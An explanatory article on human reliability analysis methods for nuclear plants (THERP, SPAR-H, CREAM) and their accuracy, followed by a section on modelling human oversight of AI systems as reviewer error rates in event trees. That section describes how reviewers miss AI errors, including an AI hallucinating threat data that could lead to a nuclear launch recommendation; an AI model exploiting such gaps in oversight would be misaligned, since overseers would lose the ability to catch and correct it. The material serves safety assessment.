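# Human reliability analysis and its use for human oversight of AI

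## What is human reliability analysis, and how does THERP estimate human error?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for working out how people may fail at a task and how likely each failure is. It was used early on in the assembly of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear power industry later adopted and extended it. A few researchers have recently begun to ask whether the same methods could help to assess people whose job is to catch an AI system's errors. The oldest and most widely used of the nuclear methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

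The demand for HRA comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA models a whole plant and combines the probabilities of many single failures into the probability of an accident. Engineers can usually calculate the chance that a pump will fail from what they know about pumps, but they cannot do the same for the operator who has to start it, so HRA has to supply that number (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). Without it, the PRA would miss much of the risk. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cite estimates that human error was a root cause in 65 to 85 percent of incidents in commercial nuclear power and 60 to 87 percent in the airline industry. These shares depend on what investigators count as a root cause, but even the low estimates are large.

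Analysts enter the operator's failure in the PRA as a *human failure event*, which is the loss of a component, system or function because a person left out a required action (an *error of omission*) or took a wrong one (an *error of commission*). The *human error probability* (HEP) is the estimated chance of failure at a defined task, per opportunity. An HEP of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred attempts. Boring and Gertman put ordinary performance between 0.01 and 0.001, and exceptionally good performance between 0.0001 and 0.00001. A *performance shaping factor* (PSF) is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP, such as time pressure, training or a badly labelled panel.

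Human reliability analysts generally attribute error to the situation rather than to a personal shortcoming, so the term does not imply blame. They also leave sabotage out of the calculation because they assume that staff intend to act in the plant's interest.

### From weapons to reactors

Sandia Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), an earlier version of the NRC course. In November 1962, Sandia's Alan Swain presented an early form of THERP at a symposium he led on "Human Error Quantification" at a Human Factors Society meeting. In a later monograph, Swain (1963) described a way to estimate how much human errors degrade a "man-machine system", extending an approach that L. W. Rook had devised for reducing errors in industrial production.

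This kind of prediction did not fit well with the rest of human factors research. Researchers mostly ran experiments on one design to improve it, so their data was specific to that design. Swain wanted to apply error rates from one task to another. Through the 1960s he and his colleagues collected these rates in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

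The move to reactors took about a decade. In 1969 Swain discussed the idea with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and in 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, known by its report number WASH-1400, used THERP in a risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Swain and Henry Guttmann then began expanding that study's treatment of human error into a handbook. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reports that they had spent two years on it by September 1978, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made the project urgent.

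That accident happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a minor malfunction shut down the Unit 2 reactor, a backup system was unavailable because staff had failed to restore it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator lights did not show its true position. The operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor vessel and shut off the supply of replacement water. Part of the core melted. Boring and Gertman's account describes an error of omission before the accident and an error of commission during it, and a PRA has to cover both.

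Swain and Guttmann's draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) went out for comment the next year. Sandia National Laboratories' final edition followed in 1983. The Handbook, as analysts call it, contains the methods, models and tables of human error probabilities (HEPs) that make up THERP.

### Taking the task apart

The Handbook's companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), divides the work into twelve activities, from a first visit to the plant to a final meeting with the engineers who run the PRA. Bell and Swain warn that the order is not fixed and that analysts will go through the activities more than once.

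During the visit, the analyst notes conditions that could make errors more likely. In Bell and Swain's sample notes, alarm panels are numbered from right to left, metal tags on some valves are hard to read in poor light, and nothing at those valves marks their normal position. Stubs from the tags that record valve changes go into a drawer, with no apparent record of them. Each of these observations may later justify raising a human error probability (HEP). The analyst then does a talk-through, questioning an operator about a procedure until the analyst could carry it out, or at least fully follow what an operator is doing.

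In task analysis, the analyst turns this knowledge into a table, splitting each task into small units of behaviour (find the switch, turn it, confirm that the light has changed) and listing the likely omissions and commissions for each. An action counts as an error only if it could make some desired state of the system less likely. The analyst may record that an operator could pick the wrong switch on a crowded panel, but usually does not predict which one or how it would affect the plant. Bell and Swain caution against assuming that "something that should be done will always be done".

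The analyst then draws the errors as an *HRA event tree*, a diagram that forks at each step into success on the left and failure on the right. Take an example from the NRC course, in which operators must isolate the reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. They have to restore signal power, restore control power, and close a valve. If they fail to close the first valve, closing a second one will do. Three paths through the tree end in failure:

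- signal power stays off;
- signal power comes back but control power does not;
- both come back, but the operators close neither valve.

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the failure paths gives the probability of the human failure event.

### Picking a number and adjusting it

For each fork, the analyst looks for the closest match in the Handbook's 27 tables of HEPs. The value listed there is the *nominal HEP*, an estimate for a generic kind of action. If no entry fits exactly, the analyst uses or extrapolates from the value for a task that requires the operator to do something similar, even if the equipment looks different.

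Each nominal HEP has an error factor that sets its uncertainty bounds. Multiplying the HEP by the error factor gives the upper bound, and dividing by it gives the lower bound. In Kelly and Boring's example, a nominal HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has an upper bound of 0.005 and a lower bound of 0.0002. The bounds are meant to run from roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of HEPs across all the situations in which people do that task. Bell and Swain say the bounds come from judgement and warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits.

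Matching a task to the wrong row of THERP's table can produce a very inaccurate estimate. Boring and Gertman apply the range for a routine, repetitive operation, 0.003 to 0.01 errors per action, to a pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. This predicts between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance. Concert pianists don't play that many wrong notes, so a practised musical passage must not belong in that row, even though it looks repetitive.

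The analyst next adjusts the tabled values for PSFs. Unless the Handbook states otherwise, these values assume a plant running normally, no more than the optimal level of stress, adequate light and quiet, and licensed staff with at least six months in the post. For other conditions, THERP has multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 that depend on stress, type of task and experience. The analyst can also move an HEP within its bounds, towards the top if the labels are poor or downwards if the plant's tagging system is unusually good. The adjusted value is called the *basic HEP*. Bell and Swain call the decision about whether a plant departs from the industry norm "highly subjective" and offer no absolute guideline for it.

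### Dependence

The calculation so far has treated actions as independent, but often they are not. An operator who has misread the situation and left one valve open is likely to leave the next one open too, for the same reason. In THERP, *dependence* is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Stress may raise the HEPs of two actions without making them dependent. It creates dependence when it changes how people work together, for instance when nervous operators start deferring to the shift supervisor on decisions they would normally make themselves.

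THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the *conditional HEP*, the chance that a second action fails given that the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the basic HEP of the second action. Boring and Gertman print the formulas on the worksheet for SPAR-H, a later and simpler method derived from THERP.

| Dependence | Conditional HEP | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.1 | As N approaches 0 |
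|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula in effect assumes that the second failure follows automatically from the first in a fixed share of cases, and that in the rest the second action has its usual chance of failing. That share is one in twenty for low dependence, one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence.

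The last column follows from this, and it matters to anyone who relies on a second person to catch errors. However careful the second person is, the conditional HEP cannot fall below 0.05 under low dependence or below 0.5 under high dependence. When two people's failures are linked, giving the second person more training helps very little, and the only large gains come from making their failures independent.

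Analysts again use judgement to choose the level, and Bell and Swain stress that the choice depends on the situation. In one exercise from the NRC course, a supervisor reads out an emergency procedure while an operator carries it out, and the analysts assign moderate dependence between the two. The dependence model covers only cases in which one failure makes another more likely, so an analyst who thinks a first error would make people more careful needs some other basis for the estimate. Analysts using THERP historically applied the model only to steps within one human failure event, not between separate events in the same accident.

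In the isolation example, Kelly and Boring set the HEP at 0.01 for each of the two power steps and for the first valve. They set it at 0.5 for the second valve, which is about what high dependence gives for a basic HEP of 0.01. The three failure paths have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.0049, which total about 0.025. The chance of missing both valves is one in two hundred, compared with one in ten thousand if the analyst had treated them as independent.

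### Recovery, and what a check is worth

*Recovery* is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm, for example through an alarm, a later inspection or a colleague's check. To get the probability of an uncorrected error, the analyst multiplies the HEP of the original error by the probability that recovery fails. Bell and Swain suggest leaving this step until late, purely to save effort, since the analyst can skip it for errors that would hardly affect the plant's safety even if uncorrected.

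Swain and Guttmann treated checkers as fallible. They include a table of probabilities that a checker will fail to detect another person's errors, and a separate one for operators and maintenance workers who check valve operations performed by others. Another table covers walk-around inspections, in which a worker tours the plant looking for anything out of place. The probability that the same person recognises a deviant item declines from one daily round to the next. Someone who misses a wrongly set valve on Monday is less likely to notice it on Tuesday, which is another example of dependence, here between one person's successive checks.

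Suppose an operator must reopen a valve on a backup cooling line after maintenance. The nominal HEP for omitting this step is 0.005, and the analyst doubles it to 0.01 because the valve tags are hard to read. A second worker then checks the valve and, if working independently, would miss a closed valve one time in ten. (Both starting figures are illustrative and do not come from the Handbook's tables.) In a thousand such jobs, the operator forgets the valve ten times on average. If the check is independent, the checker misses one of those ten closed valves. With moderate dependence, because the checker knows the operator and expects the work to be right, the checker misses 2.3. With high dependence the checker misses 5.5, and with complete dependence all ten.

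If a third worker adds a second check, and each check is highly dependent on the one before, about three closed valves in a thousand jobs still get through. That is three times as many as with a single independent check.

### Into the risk model

The final HEP enters the PRA as the probability of a basic event, alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves. In practice, analysts first give each human failure event a deliberately pessimistic screening value, such as 0.5, and check whether the risk of an accident changes much. They carry out the full procedure only for the events where it does. Boring and Gertman report several dozen such events in a typical analysis of a commercial reactor.

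The analyst may then do a sensitivity analysis, changing one estimate or assumption at a time to see how the result changes. Finally, the human reliability analyst goes through the event trees and their assumptions with the engineers responsible for the PRA. Bell and Swain include this meeting partly because an HEP holds only for the conditions under which the analyst derived it, and they want to make sure that nobody applies it outside them.

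### Where the numbers came from

Some of the HEPs in the tables are measurements. Swain and Guttmann list their sources as nuclear plants, plant simulators, the process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. But data from reactors were scarce, and Bell and Swain write that most of the HEPs are extrapolations from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour. The argument is that if reading a gauge in a chemical works involves the same cues and the same response as reading one in a control room, the same error rate should apply. This is reasonable for gauges but weaker for diagnosis. Bell and Swain concede that most of the tabled values concern people following rules and procedures, with relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision.

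They expected better data soon, from simulator exercises and a planned data bank. But data remained scarce, partly because failures are rare. To see about ten failures at a task with an HEP of 0.001, a researcher has to watch ten thousand attempts. Decades later, Swain told Boring that he was disappointed by the failure to gather more hard data, and that he had never meant the tables to be final.

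In the draft Handbook, Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities were good enough only to compare different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and to make "gross comparisons among plants". A PRA needs better estimates than that, because it multiplies an HEP by other probabilities as though all were equally reliable. Researchers only later tested the estimates systematically against what operators do.

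## What did SPAR-H and CREAM change, and how accurate are the estimates?

THERP is slow to apply, and its tables offer little help with diagnosis. Later methods were meant to be quicker or to account better for how people think. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra put the current number of HRA methods worldwide at about fifty in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the NRC. SPAR-H and CREAM are two of the best known, and they differ from THERP in different ways.

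### SPAR-H: two base rates and eight conditions

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) for the NRC's plant risk models, and the full version dates from 2005. It replaces THERP's 27 tables with two nominal HEPs, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all mental work, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action by default, because people in a plant rarely act without thinking first.

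The analyst then rates eight PSFs: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. For diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the HEP by 10, high stress by 2 and a highly complex situation by 5, while extra time divides it by 10. If a PSF does not drive performance, or the analyst has too little information to judge it, its multiplier stays at 1. Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst may rate both complexity and time as problems when only one is the real difficulty.

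Simple multiplication can produce impossible results. Suppose a crew has barely enough time to diagnose a highly complex fault under high stress. The three multipliers come to 100, and 100 times 0.01 gives an HEP of 1.0, or certain failure. One more bad condition would push it above 1. When three or more PSFs are negative, the SPAR-H worksheet therefore uses a correction:

HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

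N is the nominal HEP and P is the product of the multipliers. In this case the formula gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. It applies the multipliers to the odds of failure instead of the probability, so odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, roughly an even chance. The result stays below 1 however large P becomes.

The correction has an odd side effect. If the crew faces only the time shortage and the complexity, there are two negative PSFs, the worksheet's correction does not apply, and the HEP is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Adding high stress brings in the correction, and the answer is still about 0.5. The conditions have become worse and the estimate has hardly moved. (Whaley and colleagues describe the correction as a remedy for results above 1, which is a different trigger from the worksheet's count of three.)

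The analyst adds the HEP for diagnosis to the HEP for action to get the HEP for the whole event. If the sum is close to 1, the analyst subtracts the product of the two to avoid double-counting cases in which both parts fail.

SPAR-H is much quicker to use than THERP, but it covers less of the analysis because it has no procedure for identifying human failure events. Its error probabilities also need justification. For this, Whaley and colleagues refer readers to a paper by Boring and Blackman, who derive the 0.001 error probability for action from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

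### CREAM: how much control does the person have?

Erik Hollnagel introduced CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, in 1998. In its basic version, the human error probability (HEP) depends on the working conditions, and the analyst studies the task only to help judge those conditions. Hollnagel argued that the conditions determine how much control people have over what they do next, and that this control largely determines how reliable they are.

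In CREAM, the analyst rates nine *common performance conditions*: the organisation, working conditions, the interface and other operational support, procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and experience, and how well the crew works together. After adjusting for conditions that affect each other, the analyst counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it. The two counts determine which of four *control modes* applies, each with its own range of failure probabilities. The working paper *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) went through all 31,104 possible combinations of ratings to see how often each mode came up.

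| Control mode | How the person chooses the next action | Probability of failure | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 4% |
| Tactical | By following a plan or procedure, with some departures | 0.001 to 0.1 | 52% |
| Opportunistic | From habit or the most obvious features of the situation | 0.01 to 0.5 | 37% |
| Scrambled | Haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 | about 7% |

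The shares count every combination equally, although some are far more common than others in real workplaces. The ranges are wide because Hollnagel intended the basic version for screening, to pick out the tasks that need a closer look.

For that closer look, the analyst uses the extended version of CREAM, assigning each step to one of four mental functions (observation, interpretation, planning or execution) and picking the most likely of 13 types of failure. Each type has a nominal probability between 0.0005 and 0.2, which the analyst multiplies by weights for the nine conditions.

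The two versions often give inconsistent probabilities. For a given set of conditions, the 13 probabilities from the extended version should fall inside the range for the control mode. Bedford and Bayley found that all 13 do so in less than 1 percent of combinations of conditions, although on average nearly 70 percent of the individual values do. One reason is that the ranges are too narrow. The most likely observation failure has a nominal probability 70 times that of the least likely, but the range for the scrambled control mode spans only a factor of 10. Bedford and Bayley conclude that the two versions are really separate methods.

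They also found that the nine conditions can change the probability of an execution failure far more than that of an interpretation failure. The largest possible weight is 93,750 times the smallest for execution and 2,400 times the smallest for interpretation. This is odd for a method built around cognition, though Hollnagel offered his numbers as plausible, not definitive.

In 2012, Hollnagel added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, his web page on the method, calling the method obsolete. He objects that it deals with how actions fail instead of how performance varies, that it looks at the human part of the system in isolation, and that it supports the idea of "error", which he considers empty. He concludes that "CREAM was a good idea at the time, but isn't any longer". These objections apply to any attempt to estimate error probabilities, so they would also count against THERP and SPAR-H.

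### ATHEANA, IDHEAS-ECA and the two "generations"

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) is a method for finding situations in which a wrong action looks right to a competent person, as it did to the operators who shut off the water at Three Mile Island. Analysts look for combinations of plant conditions, misleading signals and habits that could lead a crew into an error of commission, and only then estimate how likely they are. The NRC (2022) describes a newer method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which it needed for situations that older methods did not cover, such as shutdowns and the use of portable emergency equipment. The analyst asks how a task could fail at each of five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Twenty conditions affect the probability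 of each failure. A separate calculation gives the chance that the task takes longer than the time available.

Writers on HRA often call THERP a "first-generation" method and CREAM and ATHEANA "second-generation", but the line between the generations is hard to draw. *New methods for human reliability analysis* describes second-generation methods as ones that treat context as critical and search for situations that would challenge an operator. THERP also accounts for context through its performance shaping factors, and Bedford and Bayley note that the conditions in extended CREAM work mathematically just as those factors do, by scaling a nominal probability up or down. SPAR-H came into full use after CREAM and includes diagnosis, but it keeps THERP's basic arithmetic. The boundary therefore depends on whether methods are sorted by date, attention to thinking or attention to context, and none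 of these criteria measures how accurate the estimates are.

### Testing the predictions

Estimates can be tested for accuracy, which is how close they are to the rate at which people really fail, and for agreement, which is how similar different analysts' estimates are for the same task. Agreement is much easier to measure because it requires no data on failures, but analysts can agree and all be wrong.

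Barry Kirwan and colleagues published the best-known test of accuracy in 1997. They asked 30 practising assessors to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a quick British method) and ten used JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear fuel industry. For 23 assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the real rates. Across all three methods, 72 percent of estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate, and no method was clearly more accurate than the others.

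This is better than guesswork, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the true HEP is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 is within it, which means anywhere from one to a hundred expected failures in a thousand attempts. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

In the next large test, the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews worked through accident scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden in Norway, and teams of analysts predicted the results without having seen them. Most earlier benchmarks had compared methods only with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. The NRC's volumes on the study cover nine actions in response to a ruptured steam-generator tube and four in response to a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away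 from the reactor system. The final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), assesses 14 applications of HRA methods, including CREAM, ATHEANA, HEART, two versions of THERP combined with other methods, and two analyses with SPAR-H.

Estimates for the same action varied considerably between methods. But nearly every method had only one team applying it, so nobody could tell how much of the variation came from the method and how much from the team.

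The US HRA Empirical Study was designed to separate the two. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted how crews would perform in an American plant's training simulator. Two teams used SPAR-H, two used ATHEANA, two used ASEP (a shortened relative of THERP), and two used a package from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body. The ninth used a hybrid method. Unlike most analysts in the international study, the teams could visit the plant, interview trainers and watch a crew in training. Four crews of five operators each then ran three scenarios, and the researchers obtained results for four human failure events.

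| Scenario | Event | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and pump seal water | 2A | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then tube rupture | 1C | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then tube rupture | 1A | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Tube rupture alone | 3A | 0 of 3 | Easy |

Most of the teams put the four events in the right order, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. This supports the use Swain and Guttmann originally intended, which was comparing one arrangement with another. The absolute values were less accurate. Many teams underestimated the probability of failure in event 2A, where every crew failed. Liao and colleagues attributed this to a poor grasp of how the scenario would unfold, or to wrong assumptions drawn from the interviews with plant staff.

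Four crews are too few to show much about accuracy. If an action's true HEP were 0.3, all four crews would succeed about a quarter of the time, so the absence of failures on event 1A is compatible with almost any low or moderate estimate. Liao and colleagues therefore gave more weight to whether teams had predicted how crews would get into difficulty. More detailed study of a scenario did not necessarily lead to better HEPs, and some teams reached reasonable HEPs without identifying what had made the task hard. Such an estimate may be right by luck, and it does little to help the plant reduce the risk.

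Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H was the least consistent of the four methods, even though it gives analysts a short, fixed list of conditions to rate. Its PSF definitions overlap, and two analysts can read the same situation differently. Changing just the worksheet rating for available time from nominal to barely adequate raises the HEP tenfold.

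Every team rated event 3A the easiest, but their HEPs for it differed widely, with a couple far below the rest. Liao and colleagues infer that the field has no consensus on how often a well-trained crew fails under good conditions. That baseline rate matters a great deal in a PRA because a plant spends most of its life in good conditions.

These results may also be better than ordinary practice would produce. Some analysts had taken part in the international study and most knew its findings, so they had a better idea of what a good analysis required. Both studies also concerned trained crews following emergency procedures in control rooms, so they give little reason to trust estimates for office workers or for tasks without a procedure.

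### The main criticisms, and the replies

The shortage of data that troubled Swain persists. Xing and colleagues, who work for the NRC, write that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is occasionally large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They have sorted results from plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments into 27 tables. Twenty cover the effects of single conditions, and others cover combined conditions, the time people need, dependence, recovery, and the lowest error rates seen when everything is favourable. The NRC also has SACADA, a database of how crews perform in simulator training, which could slowly build up the numbers that one-off studies lack. The collection is a better foundation than THERP had, mainly because others can trace a value to its source and revise it. But it still includes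 expert judgement and, like THERP's tables, applies error rates from one kind of work to another.

Critics also object to HRA's reliance on judgement. The NRC (2006), in *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, names two frequent criticisms of HRA, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions, which can change the results. It responded with guidance on good practice and a review of which methods suit which problems. The US study suggests that guidance only partly helps. Analysts there disagreed over which steps to include in a timeline, whether to give credit for recovery, and what to do when the method had no factor for something that was clearly causing trouble. Some stretched the method to cover it. The usual defence is that a written judgement can be challenged, and that leaving human failures out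 of a PRA is also a judgement, and a worse one. This defence is fair if the analyst records the reasons for the judgement.

Critics also doubt that anyone can understand skilled work by dividing it into steps. Hollnagel rejected CREAM partly for this reason, and French (2011) argues that HRA methods need further research and development before they can properly guide managers of complex systems. The US study gives the critics some support, because analysts tended to consider the thinking involved in the first diagnosis but leave out the thinking operators do while following a procedure. In complicated scenarios, the analysts therefore missed what made the task hard. A method such as IDHEAS-ECA can reduce this problem by covering understanding and decision-making in each critical task. The problem would remain to some degree, because a PRA needs a probability for a defined event, and someone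 has to decide where that event begins and ends.

Errors of commission remain a weak point. Operators can omit only a few required actions but can take an almost unlimited number of wrong ones, and analysts must think of those wrong actions before they can assess them. ATHEANA offers a way to search for them, but its guidance is open-ended and it relies heavily on the analyst's skill in estimating a probability from a scenario. The simulator studies provide little evidence on whether such searches work. In the US study, the researchers defined events in forms such as "fails to perform X within t minutes". A crew might fail in that way because it did something wrong, but the test did not require analysts to predict harmful actions outside the required task.

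Dependence is the crudest part of SPAR-H's arithmetic. The method borrows THERP's five levels, which treat dependence between small steps as normal. SPAR-H applies them between whole events, where Whaley and colleagues argue that dependence should be the exception. They consider two failures dependent if the same mistaken understanding of the situation led to both, and new information can break the link by correcting that understanding. On this view, two failures aren't dependent just because the same crew made them a few minutes apart, and the analyst has to explain what false belief would have lasted from one to the other.

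SPAR-H has a blunter rule for checkers. If a check is the third event in a series, the analyst must assume at least moderate dependence, and if it is the fourth, at least high dependence, unless they can give a compelling reason for less. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts were applying this rule too widely. They restrict it to recoveries in which the checker stands over the operator's shoulder and the relationship between the two matters, for instance because they know and trust each other and the check involves no form. CREAM has no separate rule for dependence. It links two tasks only through the nine conditions they share, so once the analyst has rated those, the method treats a second person's failure as independent of the first's.

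## How can a person's oversight of an AI system be modelled with these methods?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify how reliable that oversight has to be. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

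These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

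When the rules do apply, someone will have to judge what counts as effective. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Article 14, argues that providers must meet a standard of effectiveness, so the requirement means nothing if they never find out whether their measures against automation bias worked. The closest Article 14 comes to a reliability rule is its requirement for remote biometric identification. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have "separately" verified it. A human reliability analyst would want to know how independent the two checks are, because the second may add very little if the second person sees the first one's verdict.

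### Oversight as a claim about a failure rate

A *reviewer* is a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and who can stop or correct them. Anyone who counts a reviewer as a safeguard assumes something about how often the reviewer fails. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that the main question for AI-assisted safety review is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors.

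Some recent studies already assign a number to how reliably a person oversees an AI system. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates US food-benefit cases in which an AI system flags possible payment errors and a person corrects them. It assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect and that the person corrects 80 percent of the real errors flagged, so 64 percent of detectable errors get corrected. If people review only the flagged cases, the person's reliability matters as much as the AI's, since lowering either figure to 60 percent results in 17 jurisdictions reaching the study's target.

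*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI agents together with the people who check them. Two systems auditing clinical records had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent with human help, one needed a person to review 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent. This calculation requires a model of human oversight, which HRA could supply by estimating the reviewer's failure rate from conditions such as the time available, the interface and training. The estimate might be poor, but other people could see what it was based on, and the organisation could see which condition to change first.

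An explicit failure rate can also go into a wider risk model, and several groups want to build such models for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because advanced AI has little failure history. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt fault trees, event trees and other classical techniques, and suggest that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Neither abstract lists HRA among the methods, but both approaches would need it wherever a person could stop an AI's error from causing harm.

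Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, apply the argument to nuclear weapons. They consider a promise of human control inadequate and want states to agree on a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Their sample event tree starts with an AI system hallucinating threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data, or operators may double-check it against the source. If both fail, the false data shapes a recommendation to strike. Saltini and Pan do not mention human reliability analysis, but the operators' branch of the tree needs a human error probability for their failure to catch the false data.

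That HEP might have to be very low. Suppose, for illustration, that false threat data appears once a year, automatic checks miss one case in a thousand, and every case the operators miss leads to a launch. To stay within the limit, the operators could miss at most one in ten thousand of the cases that reach them. This is at the edge of what the NRC's training course calls exceptionally good performance, and Kirwan's accuracy test suggests that HRA could not reliably confirm a rate that low. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

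### The event tree

In THERP's terms, reviewing an AI's output is a form of recovery, because the reviewer may catch an error the AI made. The simplest event tree has two forks, one for whether the AI's output is right or wrong and one for whether the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

| AI's output | Reviewer | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | The work goes ahead | (1 − e) × (1 − f) |
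| Right | Rejects | Good work is blocked | (1 − e) × f |
| Wrong | Rejects | The error is caught | e × (1 − m) |
| Wrong | Accepts | The error gets through | e × m |

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, m is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong output, and f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct one. The tree contains two human failure events, with m and f as their human error probabilities. An analyst has to estimate both, because a reviewer who rejects every output has an m of 0 but lets no correct outputs through.

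The second fork combines several steps. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. For example, a reviewer could spot an error but press the stop button too late.

The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019 shows why the last condition needs its own fork. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, analyse it with Phoenix, a recent HRA method. A faulty sensor led the Boeing 737 MAX's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots stopped this by cutting the power to the system the software was using, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again. In the simple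 tree, cutting the power would count as a successful rejection. Jafarli and Al-Douri split the response into five tasks and find the highest HEP for the manual adjustment. The software followed a fixed rule, so this is more a case of people overriding automation than overseeing AI, and they leave the AI's own failure modes to future work.

### A proposal for nuclear control rooms

Little has been written on using HRA for the oversight of AI, and nearly all of it is recent. The fullest worked proposal so far appears to come from Michael Hildebrandt of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. His *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026) summarises six reports on AI in nuclear plant operations, the fifth of which is on HRA. In his scenarios, the AI advises an operator, who then acts. The wiki's *PSA Integration* gives the same four outcomes as the tree above, but uses "follows" and "overrides" instead of "accepts"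 and "rejects".

In Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt adds three human failure events to the usual list: following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting hallucinated information as fact. The third can overlap with the first, since an operator may follow incorrect advice because they believed hallucinated information. An analyst who includes both in a PRA would have to define them so that the same mistake does not count twice.

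Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* proposes new PSFs: the AI's reliability at the type of task, how well the operator's trust matches that reliability, how clearly the AI communicates, and how specific its recommendations are. A wrong recommendation is more dangerous when it is specific, because the operator is more likely to act on it.

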